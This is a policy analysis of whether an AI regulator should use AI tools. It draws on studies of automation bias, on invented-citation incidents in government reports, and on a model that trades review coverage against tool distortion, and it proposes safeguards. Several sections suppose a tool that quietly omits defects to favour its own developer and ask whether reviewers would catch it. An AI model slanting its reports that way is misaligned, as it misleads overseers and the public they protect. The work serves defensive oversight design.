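*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports an experiment on how much the source material matters to reviewers. The researchers planted errors in an AI agent's work on patient records and asked other models to find them. Reviewing models that saw only the agent's final answer could not tell work with errors that left the answer unchanged from correct work, and they flagged 56 percent of the correct work as faulty. Their overall score for telling faulty work from correct work, where 0 means no ability to do so, reached 0.75 once they could also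 see the agent's steps and the patient records. Changing the reviewers' instructions changed the score by at most 0.10.

These reviewers were models, so their scores do not predict how well officials would do. But a person who hasn't seen the original record can't check a reported value against it either. Telling staff to be critical, as the Commission's guidelines do, will probably help less than requiring them to open that record.

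### Invented sources in two government documents

In July 2025, the consultancy Deloitte completed a report for the Australian government on the IT system that helps enforce conditions on unemployment benefits. In a letter that the Australian Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that its team had used generative AI just before delivering the report to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff trained to check AI output against its sources then reviewed the results, but they corrected some errors and missed others.

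A welfare academic found several of the remaining errors and alerted a journalist. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) lists two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. The report cited one of them on five pages. Paoli (2025) reported that the alleged errors also included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings and recommendations stood.

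South Africa's government made a similar mistake in its draft national AI policy. The Cabinet approved the draft in March 2026, and the communications department published it for comment on 10 April. About two weeks later, News24 reported that some of the draft's sources did not exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that he called unverified AI-generated citations the most plausible explanation.

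According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, at least six of the draft policy's 67 references were fictitious. The department suspended two officials, who acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. Its director-general also pointed to a document translated from Spanish as the source of the references, so ChatGPT may not have invented them during the editing. ITWeb reported that Malatsi told parliament his department had not verified each reference individually. In September, Malatsi promised a new draft by March, according to Schutters's *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026).

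These were errors, and neither case shows any attempt at influence by an AI company or a model. They matter because invented references are among the easiest problems for a reviewer to catch. Someone who looked up 20 of the 67 South African references at random would have had about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of six invented ones. At three minutes per reference, the check would have taken an hour.

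The South African review failed because nobody looked up the references. Deloitte's failure is more worrying, because its staff were trained in this kind of review and still missed several errors. Looking up references also would not have revealed a real study that a model had left out.

### How often experts accept wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice from a machine and to overlook problems the machine did not flag. Overlooking problems is the greater danger for a regulator whose AI tool is biased towards a company, because its bias would mostly lie in playing down problems.

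Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated rather than written by a language model, so the experiment measures how people respond to apparent AI advice, not how they use a particular tool.

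*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the ratings that a system built on language models gave to teaching videos, then asked experts to verify the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the four-point errors but only 29 percent of the two-point errors. They changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21 percent) as when it was right (17 percent).

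Suppose a regulator's AI tool omits one serious defect in ten and officials catch 44 percent of those omissions. The regulator would still miss 5.6 percent of serious defects because of the tool. The real figure could be higher, because the slants researchers have measured in commercial models are mostly small, and the experts in *EduPanel* were worst at catching small errors.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US military academy at West Point had about 60 percent lower odds of following wrong advice from an AI decision aid than the general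 public did.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers could not reliably distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the language model's text. However, the test looked for systematic differences and could easily have missed a tool that misled a physician in one case out of fifty.

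Officials at an AI regulator are more like these professionals than like online workers, so they would probably resist bad advice better than the general public. But the radiologists were also professionals, doing a familiar task.

### Green's objection to human review

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring human review can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some let officials override an algorithm, and others demand "meaningful" oversight.

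Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works reliably. Under the first, an official can approve every output without reading it and still count as having made the decision. The EDPS's ban on fully automated decisions with significant effects has this weakness, although its separate rule on checking output goes further. Officials who can override an algorithm often do so badly. American judges, for example, frequently rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations, which are meant to make oversight meaningful, can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

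He also argues that promising human review makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. If the tool then causes harm, the agency's leaders and the supplier can blame the official who approved its output. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

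South African members of parliament similarly feared that the department would use the two suspended officials as scapegoats. At the AI Office, the rule that staff must check GPT@EC's answers could become a reason not to test whether the tool's models favour their developers. Staff would then be responsible for catching a bias that nobody had measured.

The New York courts tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found that the courts' rules also call for evidence that does not exist, such as the tools' error rates. Without that evidence, a lawyer cannot know which parts of a document need the closest check.

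### When people add something to AI

The best reply to Green is that much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge has no document to check such a prediction against, and the algorithm may predict better than the judge. An official with an AI summary of a safety report, however, can check it against the report, and may interpret the report more accurately than the model does.

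A large review of experiments supports this reply. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured each difference as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 percent of people without it.

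However, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, people identifying birds in photographs were 81 percent accurate and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate and the AI again 73 percent, but together they reached 69 percent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that knowing when to distrust the AI's answer depends on being good at the task.

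Human review should therefore work best where officials are more capable than the tool, as they may be today when judging a company's safety case. This advantage could shrink as models improve, or if staff read fewer original reports each year and their own judgment weakens.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g of 0.53). In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g of −0.35). AI agents did nearly all the work, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

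People and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it supports reserving some judgments for officials rather than asking them to approve a model's judgment on everything.

These averages measure accuracy rather than independence. A tool that hid only its own developer's defects could still raise officials' average accuracy, and a regulator that adopted it for that reason would become less independent.

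Green does not want to remove human reviewers either. He proposes that before an agency uses a tool, it should justify in writing why the tool suits the decision, show evidence that its staff can oversee the tool, and win public approval. The reply to his argument weakens the claim that review cannot work, but an agency still needs to show that its own review works.

### Four ways to review AI's work

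The illustrative 90-hour case shows what different kinds of review would cost. With AI it takes 54 hours before anyone checks the output, which leaves up to 36 hours for review. The hours of review in this table are assumptions:

| Type of review | What it is likely to catch | Hours of review per case | Net speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the finished summary | Statements that look implausible | 2 | 1.6 |
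| Form a view before seeing the summary | Omissions and slants in the parts the official has read | 17 | 1.3 |
| Check every claim against its source | False statements and misquotations | 12 | 1.4 |
| Repeat one case in ten without AI | Errors, omissions and slants in the repeated cases | 11 | 1.4 |

Approving a finished summary is quick because the official reads only the model's text, but this review catches little beyond what the official already knows to be wrong.

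An official who forms a view first might spend 15 hours on the most important third of the documents, write down a provisional judgment, and then read the AI's summary in two hours. Green and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) both cite evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, but people can still change a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether a measurement was above or below a threshold before they saw an AI's advice. They then switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correctly in 29 and wrongly in 38. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

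Recording officials' first views would also let a supervisor review every case in which an official changed their mind after reading the AI's answer, and check whether the changes tended to favour the tool's developer. This shows the model's influence on the official more directly than any of the other methods.

The best evidence of saving time without losing accuracy is for checking each claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a source-citing assistant for courts reviewing debt cases and tested it with 66 law students. On the legal requirements that involved the most searching through documents, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent, a net speed-up of about 1.5 times.

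But the courts have a list of requirements to check, so a missing answer would leave a visible gap. There is no complete list of everything that could be wrong with a safety report, so an official could spend six minutes confirming each of the 120 claims in a summary and still not learn that it left out a failed test.

Repeating a whole case without AI can reveal that omission if the second official has not seen the first one's work. If repeating a case takes 90 hours and the regulator repeats one case in ten, this adds an average of nine hours per case to the two needed for approval. The regulator would also have to repeat some cases that officials did by hand, because people make mistakes without AI too. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that a Los Angeles court had granted, and found that 4 percent had major defects and should not have been granted at all.

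Repeating a sample of cases suits a regulator that has many. If a tool distorts one case in ten, a sample of 30 has only about a 4 percent chance of including no distorted cases. But a regulator that repeats one case in ten would need 300 cases to get a sample that large. With 30 cases, it would repeat three, and if the tool distorted only the case about its own developer, the sample would have a 90 percent chance of missing it.

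### The time that thorough review takes

Each method misses something that another could catch, so a cautious regulator might want to combine them. An official would form a view first (15 hours) and then check every claim in the summary (12 hours), and a colleague would repeat one case in ten (an average of nine hours per case). These checks add up to 36 hours, which would bring the case back to 90 hours. The regulator might make better decisions than it would without AI, but it would not finish more cases.

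Different assumptions would change the total, but omissions would still be hard to check for. An official can confirm a quotation by finding one sentence, but has to read the whole report to confirm that a summary has left out nothing important, which is the work that AI was supposed to save. Review therefore takes the least time for false statements and the most for omissions, which are how a model could most easily favour a company.

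People also check less when checking is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing a labelling task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. At a regulator with a backlog, the 17-hour review could gradually turn into the two-hour one, with the official still signing the file. To prevent this, managers would have to set aside time for staff to read the original documents and accept that they would close fewer cases.

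## When does a safeguard that slows the regulator make oversight worse?

A safeguard that slows a regulator makes oversight worse if leaving some cases unhandled does more harm than the bias the safeguard prevents would have done. A ban on AI keeps the tool from influencing officials' decisions, but officials finish fewer cases. Lighter safeguards, such as a longer human review, involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

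### The argument for adopting AI early

In an April 2025 essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob argues that slow adoption of AI is dangerous in itself. She writes about the US federal government, but most of her argument applies to an AI regulator.

She starts from a gap between government and industry in AI use. When she wrote, private-sector job listings were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. She expects the gap to grow because agencies will still lack technical staff and buy software slowly, and officials who try something new will still risk blame for little reward. Companies, meanwhile, get early access to the best models and can spend their earnings from AI on using more of it.

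If AI improves at an accelerating pace, even a constant delay widens the gap between a regulator's tools and those of the companies it oversees. Suppose tools double in capability every year and the regulator is always one year behind. If its tools score 1 today, a company's score 2. Three years later the scores are 8 and 16, so the gap has grown from 1 to 8.

Vaintrob's figures predate the offers of AI services to US agencies for a dollar a year, so agencies' access to AI has probably improved since. But the discounts do little to relieve the shortage of technical staff.

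She thinks delay also makes rushed adoption more likely. Pressure to automate builds while an agency waits, and after a highly visible failure its managers may install AI with little time to test it. The models will be more capable by then, and fewer companies may sell them. Suppose the AI Office banned its own use of AI and then faced several incidents like the Hugging Face break-in within a month. If the Commission lifted the ban to clear the backlog, officials would be using an unfamiliar tool on some of their most serious cases.

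Vaintrob also expects agencies to drop burdensome safeguards when they lack the capacity to comply, especially in a crisis, when the safeguards are most needed. While it is in force, a clumsy safeguard can use up staff time that better ones need, or make an unsafe system look safe, which is close to Green's objection to human review. She prefers safeguards that are easy to implement, keep working as AI improves and stay in place during a crisis.

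Vaintrob does not recommend adopting AI as fast as possible. She warns that whoever controls a government's AI systems could shape what those systems do, and that oversight of AI companies could weaken if agencies automate critical work. Even steady adoption could backfire if officials get used to the risks and want more automation than they can safely handle. She suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it, and making sure qualified staff can take over if automated systems fail. An official who has never assessed a safety report by hand could not take over, so her advice also supports reserving some tasks for staff.

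Critics objected that the United States lacked the will to regulate AI rather than the competence, and that officials who depended on AI tools would be even less willing to restrict the companies behind them. She replied that a government needs both, and that a government without its own expertise, or with only one supplier, would be easier to influence. The point about political will applies less to the AI Office, which already has a law to enforce, but the point about dependence applies fully.

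Critics also objected that she gives no evidence that gradual adoption is safer, and asked why an agency would rush to install a technology that had just failed. She replied that the failure might be the government's own, such as a cyberattack that exposed weak systems. This is plausible, but it is a scenario, not a documented pattern. Officials could also gain the experience they need before a crisis by working on minor cases. Her argument is therefore strong against a full ban but much weaker against reserving the most serious work.

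### How much distortion justifies a ban?

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. All its figures are illustrative. It measures the protection that a regulator provides as

protection = C × (1 − q)

where C is harm-weighted coverage, the share of all preventable harm that lies in the cases officials review, and q is distortion, the share of a review's value lost to a misleading tool. A ban reduces q to 0 but also lowers C.

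Suppose a unit of 36 officials has 54,000 working hours a year and receives 1,200 cases. A case takes 90 hours by hand or 60 with AI, as in the earlier example, so officials can review 600 cases without AI and 900 with it. If every case carries the same potential harm, C is 50 percent under a ban and 75 percent with AI. The ban protects people better only if

0.50 > 0.75 × (1 − q)

which requires q to exceed one third. The tool would have to destroy more than a third of the value of the average review before officials did better without it.

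As long as officials have more cases than they can finish, the level of distortion that would justify banning a tool depends only on the tool's net speed-up, *s*, and equals 1 − 1/*s*. For a tool with a net speed-up of 1.1, a distortion of about 9 percent would be enough.

### When a few cases carry most of the harm

Real cases differ greatly in importance. A missing summary of training data rarely endangers anyone, while a flawed safety report on a frontier model might. Suppose 120 of the 1,200 cases account for 90 percent of the potential harm, and officials recognise these cases and review them first.

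Officials now reach all 120 grave cases with or without AI. Under a ban they also have time for 480 of the other 1,080, which brings protection to 94.4 percent. With AI they reach 780 of the others, and protection is 97.2 percent × (1 − q). The 300 extra cases add only 2.8 percentage points, so a ban protects more once q exceeds about 2.9 percent.

The regulator could also have staff handle the 120 grave cases without AI and use AI for the minor ones. The grave cases would take 10,800 hours, which leaves time for 720 minor cases. Protection is then 96.7 percent − 6.7 percent × q, because distortion affects only the minor cases.

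| Distortion (q) | Full ban | AI throughout | Grave cases reserved for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 94.4 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| 2 percent | 94.4 | 95.3 | 96.5 |
| 5 percent | 94.4 | 92.4 | 96.3 |
| 20 percent | 94.4 | 77.8 | 95.3 |
| 40 percent | 94.4 | 58.3 | 94.0 |

Reserving the grave cases beats using AI throughout once the distortion, q, exceeds about 0.6 percent, and it beats a ban until q reaches one third. Compared with using AI throughout, it loses about half a percentage point of protection if the tool has no bias and gains about four points if distortion is 5 percent. It has this advantage only because harm is concentrated in the grave cases. If all 1,200 cases mattered equally, reserving 120 of them would never be the best policy, since AI throughout would be better when distortion was below one third and a ban would be better above that.

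Two people who agree about a tool's bias can therefore still disagree about a ban if they differ on how concentrated the harm is. In the earlier example, the tool omitted one serious defect in ten, and distortion was still 5.6 percent after officials had checked its work. A ban would be better than using AI throughout if harm was as concentrated as in the table, but much worse if harm was spread evenly.

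The same calculation applies to slower kinds of human review. If officials form their own view before they read the AI's summary, a case takes 71 hours instead of 60. When stakes are equal, coverage falls from 75 to 63 percent. If the 60-hour review leaves a distortion of 20 percent, the 71-hour review must reduce it to about 5 percent to justify the extra time. When harm is concentrated, the longer review lowers coverage by only 1.3 percentage points, so reducing distortion from 5 percent to 3.7 percent would be enough.

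### When staff cannot finish the grave cases by hand

The low threshold of 2.9 percent holds only while officials can review every grave case without AI. A grave case may take much longer than 90 hours, because staff might have to test the model, question its developer and defend the decision in court. This table shows the effect of longer grave cases, assuming that AI still cuts their length by a third and that officials spend any remaining time on minor cases.

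| Hours per grave case by hand | Protection under a ban | Protection with AI, before distortion | Distortion that justifies a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 94.4 percent | 97.2 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 450 | 90.0 percent | 92.8 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 600 | 67.5 percent | 90.9 percent | 25.8 percent |
| 900 | 45.0 percent | 67.5 percent | 33.3 percent |

At 450 hours each, the 120 grave cases take up all 54,000 hours, and the threshold has barely moved. Beyond that point, officials under a ban have to leave some grave cases unopened. If a grave case takes 900 hours by hand or 600 with AI, they can finish 60 without AI and 90 with it, so the threshold returns to one third. Officials would be right to ignore the minor cases here. A grave case carries 81 times the potential harm of a minor one and takes ten times as long, so an hour spent on it protects against about eight times as much potential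 harm.

Reserving the grave cases no longer helps either, because they use all the available time and the policy becomes the same as a ban.

For the AI Office, whether such a safeguard makes oversight worse depends on how many models it has to supervise. If the 36 officials spent all their time on the 30 or so companies that received information requests in August, they would have 1,800 hours for each company. With 200 models to supervise, they would have 270 hours per model. If the number of models grows as the chairs of the Code's safety chapter expect and the staff does not, a rule that reduces protection only slightly in 2026 could become harmful within a few years, even if the rule stays the same.

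### What the model leaves out

Officials often don't know which cases are grave until they have looked into them. If they had to choose cases at random, they would on average cover half of the harm by hand and three quarters with AI, so a ban would again improve oversight only if AI's distortion exceeded one third. If they could recognise four in five grave cases, that threshold would fall to about 8 percent. A regulator therefore gains more from reviewing many cases when it knows less about them in advance.

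The regulator might use AI to find the grave cases, but sorting mistakes could undo the benefit of reserving those cases for officials. Suppose the tool mistakes 12 of the 120 grave cases for minor ones. Even if its reviews were perfect, four of the 12 would probably go unreviewed, and protection would fall from 96.7 to 93.7 percent, below the 94.4 percent under the ban. If the tool ranked all 12 at the bottom, officials would review none of them and protection would be 87.8 percent. If officials sorted all 1,200 cases by hand, at five hours each, protection would fall by only about one percentage point, to 95.7 percent. Officials would make sorting mistakes too, but theirs would be less likely to favour the tool's developer.

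A single figure for q also does not show where the distortion occurs. Suppose the tool removes 10 percent of the value of reviewing grave cases and none of the value of reviewing other cases. Averaged over the 900 cases that officials review with AI, distortion is 1.3 percent. A manager who compared this average with the 2.9 percent threshold would conclude that AI was safe to use for every case, but protection would then be 88.2 percent, six points lower than under a ban. A regulator that tests its tool therefore needs to test it on grave cases, even though minor ones are more common.

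Averages can also mislead when the same error affects every file. Suppose the tool has a 95 percent chance of having no bias and a 5 percent chance of destroying half the value of every review. Expected distortion is 2.5 percent, which makes AI throughout slightly better than a ban on average, but in the bad case protection falls to 49 percent. If the harm is reversible, the regulator can discover the bias, reopen the files and order companies to fix what it missed. It cannot undo the harm if a company has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. The possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to accept somewhat lower average protection to avoid the worst result.

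Some of the model's other omissions understate the case for AI. The model assumes that an official working by hand loses nothing to error, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did better on average than people alone. If a tool helped officials find defects they would have missed, q could be negative, and a ban would then have no advantage in this model. The model also leaves out deterrence. A company that expects the regulator to review three cases in four may take more care than one that expects it to review half.

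### Whether procedure slows regulators down

The case against burdensome safeguards assumes that they noticeably slow a regulator. American legal scholars have argued about a similar assumption for decades. US agencies usually make rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and issuing a final version. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) described this process as so laden with extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews that agencies were starting to look for ways around it that involved less public participation. Scholars call this condition "ossification".

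Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked the claim against 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued from proposals made between 1950 and 1990. They divided the period at the end of 1975, when ossification had supposedly set in. The share of rules that the department finished within 200 days of proposing them fell from about 80 percent before that date to about 40 percent after it. But the department also issued over 50 percent more rules a year after 1975, and it completed 88 percent of its proposals, compared with 89 percent earlier. Only 17 rules in the whole study took five years or more.

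Some of the extra time seems to have gone into better explanations. The average proposal from the department's National Park Service grew from 1,161 to 3,206 words, and the average final rule from 849 to 4,014. One 1959 rule dismissed all public comments in a single sentence, and readers could not tell from it whether anyone had commented.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study had tested the wrong rules. He agreed that agencies can quickly issue most rules, which are uncontroversial, but argued that ossification affects the roughly 100 rules a year with high economic stakes. He also objected that the study started timing too late, since agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal. Wagner and colleagues, whom Pierce cites, followed 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules and found that they took an average of four years before the proposal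 and a year and a half after it.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a shorter version of the reply, adds that agencies rarely meet Congress's deadlines. Pierce concedes that nobody has systematically studied a large number of the high-stakes rules.

Even when a rule takes a very long time, the delay alone does not show what caused it. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that a delay during White House review could equally come from uncertainty about the policy or a quarrel inside the agency. The review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, lists earlier research that also found little effect. In one study of 150 environmental rules, White House review was barely associated with how long the rules took.

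More recent evidence is similar. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and concluded that fears about procedural oversight may be exaggerated, though agency leaders may judge their own speed leniently. Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) write that many people blame complex procedures for weak government, but that no one had systematically compared such procedures across states and over time.

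There is little evidence that procedure generally paralyses regulators. The Interior Department issued more rules under heavier procedures, although the budgets of its two most productive agencies also grew. Unlike a new procedure, a restriction on AI use adds no step, but it stops the regulator from saving time on each case. Pierce's objection still applies to AI regulators. An office could close as many files as ever and report healthy annual statistics while its few most important cases fell years behind.

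McGarity's worry about agencies avoiding rulemaking also applies. If a restriction made formal cases much slower, the AI Office could rely even more on informal compliance dialogues, which outsiders can't easily examine.

### What slow drug approval cost

The best-known attempt to measure the harm done by regulatory caution comes from drug regulation. In 1962, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and removed the 180-day limit on decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) reports that the average number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula never sold before) fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

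The economist used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. From this relationship, he estimated that about 41 new drugs would have been introduced each year after 1962 without the law, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the law had reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

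Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

This estimate leaves out drug safety, which he treated in a separate study, so it excludes the benefit of any injuries that the slower process prevented. An AI regulator's reviews are meant largely to prevent injuries and similar harm, so the estimate is little help in deciding whether they should be faster. His method is more useful than his result because it counts the losses from delaying good products as well as those from approving bad ones.

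Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, applied similar reasoning to the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 and found unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy. He also describes a harm that earlier calculations missed, which is that many patients waiting for the FDA use treatments outside its control that may be unsafe or useless. An AI ban at a regulator could likewise push some officials towards unapproved chatbots.

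Seidman, a political scientist, described the policy community's reception of early estimates like these as "exceedingly chilly". He explained that nobody can know the risks and benefits of drugs precisely, and that people weigh them by values they may not share. People can also identify a patient injured by an approved drug, but usually not one who died waiting for approval. Similarly, if an AI tool misled the AI Office, journalists could eventually find the file and name the official who signed it, but there would be no file for a case the Office never opened. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to restrict AI more than the public interest requires.

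### Who gains from a slow regulator

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so a slow decision reduces the company's sales and may deny patients a cure, but it also keeps a dangerous drug off the market. Under the AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model without the AI Office's approval, and the model normally stays in use while the Office investigates. A slow decision therefore favours the developer and leaves users exposed to any harm the model causes.

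The illustrative unit of 36 officials receives 1,200 cases a year and finishes 600 without AI, so 600 are waiting at the end of the first year. If officials take cases in order of arrival, a company joining the list at that point would wait a year. With AI, officials finish 900 cases a year and 300 are waiting, so the wait would be four months. The extra eight months without AI would keep a drug away from patients, but would leave people exposed to a dangerous AI model that was already on the market.

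A developer that expected an unfavourable decision would therefore benefit from a ban on the AI Office using AI, even though supporters of the ban want to limit developers' influence. The benefit would be smaller if the case were serious enough for officials to prioritise it. An honest developer might prefer a quick decision, because an open investigation can frighten customers.

Steamboats posed a similar problem in the nineteenth century, because they were already carrying passengers when their boilers exploded. Pierce describes how Congress responded in 1852 by creating a board that could write safety rules. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but it had no other procedures to follow and its decisions weren't subject to review by federal courts. It took the necessary measures within five years. The example supports acting quickly when a dangerous technology is already in use,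 although one successful board doesn't show that regulators usually do well without court review.

If a regulator suspended a model during an investigation, a delay would no longer leave people exposed to a model that might be harmful. The developer would also have a strong interest in resolving the matter quickly, as Anthropic did when the US government's export controls took Fable 5 out of use in June 2026. But if the suspicion were mistaken, every user would go without a useful model until the regulator finished, so faster reviews would still matter.

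Regulators sometimes delay decisions deliberately. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) argues that US agencies speed up rules when the political climate is favourable and delay them when it is not, to weaken oversight by Congress, the president and the courts. An AI regulator reluctant to penalise a developer could also delay the case, and a ban on the regulator's own use of AI would create a backlog that it could blame for the delay.

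## Which safeguards protect independence at the least cost in capacity?

The safeguards that use the least capacity target a particular weakness rather than AI use in general. A regulator can limit what officials use AI for, change the tool, or find capacity elsewhere so that it needs AI less. In the illustrative unit of 36 officials, each person works 1,500 hours a year, so a safeguard that takes 1,500 hours a year uses the equivalent of one official's time.

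### Reserving some tasks for staff

The illustrative figures supported handling grave cases without AI, but a regulator also needs to decide which tasks within a case staff should do without it. The regulator could decide most of these by considering how much harm a wrong answer could cause, whether it could correct the answer later, and whether an official could check the answer against a source much faster than doing the work by hand. Staff should do a task without AI if a wrong answer could cause serious harm and would be hard to correct or check.

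| Task | Could a mistake cause serious harm? | Can the regulator correct it later? | Is the answer quick to check? | Reserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a company's letter | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding the refusal rates in a safety report | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Marking contradictions in a draft guideline | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deciding which incident reports can wait | Yes | Often not | No | Yes |
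| Judging whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable | Yes | Not if anyone can download the model | No | Yes |

Handling the 120 grave cases without AI adds 3,600 hours a year, the work of 2.4 officials, because each case takes 90 hours instead of 60. Sorting all 1,200 incoming cases by hand, at five hours each, would take another four officials. The regulator could reduce this work with fixed rules, starting with the order of the Code of Practice's reporting deadlines, which already differ by kind of harm. AI could then be allowed to move a report up the list but never down, which would prevent a tool from lowering the priority of a report about its own developer.

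Reserving a judgment for staff achieves little unless they also read the main documents themselves. That reading accounts for most of the lost capacity, but it keeps their skills in practice.

### Keeping a company's model out of its own cases

Software can enforce company separation by checking which company a file is about and offering only other companies' models. It should also exclude models built on that company's models. Nvidia built some of its Nemotron models on Meta's Llama, for example, so the software should not offer those for a case about Meta.

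The regulator needs a second tool for this, but it should have one anyway in case it loses access to the first. Suppose a tenth of the unit's 900 cases a year concern its main supplier, and the second tool is weaker and adds six hours to each. Separation would then take an extra 540 hours a year, about a third of one official's time. This is a small loss of capacity for removing the slant that the supplier has the clearest motive to introduce.

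For industry-wide work, such as an information request that 30 companies answer, a regulator could have another company's model read each company's reply, using the same fixed questions, and let staff compare the answers. This depends on contracts that stop the model's developer from reading a rival's confidential material. Using another company's model would not work for a guideline that binds every developer, because they may all gain from a weaker rule. Officials would have to write the important parts themselves or use a model that no frontier developer built.

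### Use logs and emergency waivers

A regulator that logged its AI use could see which judgments a model had influenced. California already requires something similar of its police. According to Pillsbury's *California AI Law Table*, SB 524 makes police agencies disclose AI use on each page of an official report. They must also keep the AI drafts and a record of who changed what and which inputs they used.

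An AI regulator's log should record the model and its version, the documents it received, the question and the answer. Software can capture all of this, and the official would add only what they used the answer for. At 15 minutes per case, logging would take the unit 225 hours a year. If the regulator later found a slant in a version of its tool that staff had used for two months, it could reopen about 150 files instead of all 900.

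Publishing the log of AI use lets outsiders check whether officials follow the rules, but publishing it immediately could reveal an investigation. The regulator could publish monthly totals immediately and each case's entries after the case closes. A log cannot show whether an answer was slanted, and it won't include chatbot use on an official's private phone. It also has little value if nobody reads it, so someone should regularly compare a few entries with the case files.

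Strict limits also need an emergency waiver, because staff might be unable to sort incidents by hand if several serious ones arrived in one week. Agreeing the terms beforehand is better than dropping the limits under pressure. A senior official outside the case team could suspend one named restriction for 14 days and publish the reason. Staff would later redo a sample of the affected judgments without AI.

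The waiver could become routine. A regulator with a permanent backlog can always call it an emergency, and 26 waivers in a row would suspend the rule for a year. Limiting the regulator to three waivers a year, unless someone outside it approves more, would make this harder. Company separation should stay in force during a waiver, because an emergency is likely to concern a particular company's model. Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of outside AI experts whom a government could bring in during a crisis, which could make some waivers unnecessary.

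### Several models instead of one

A regulator could give the same safety report to models from several companies, so that one might notice what another missed. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones.

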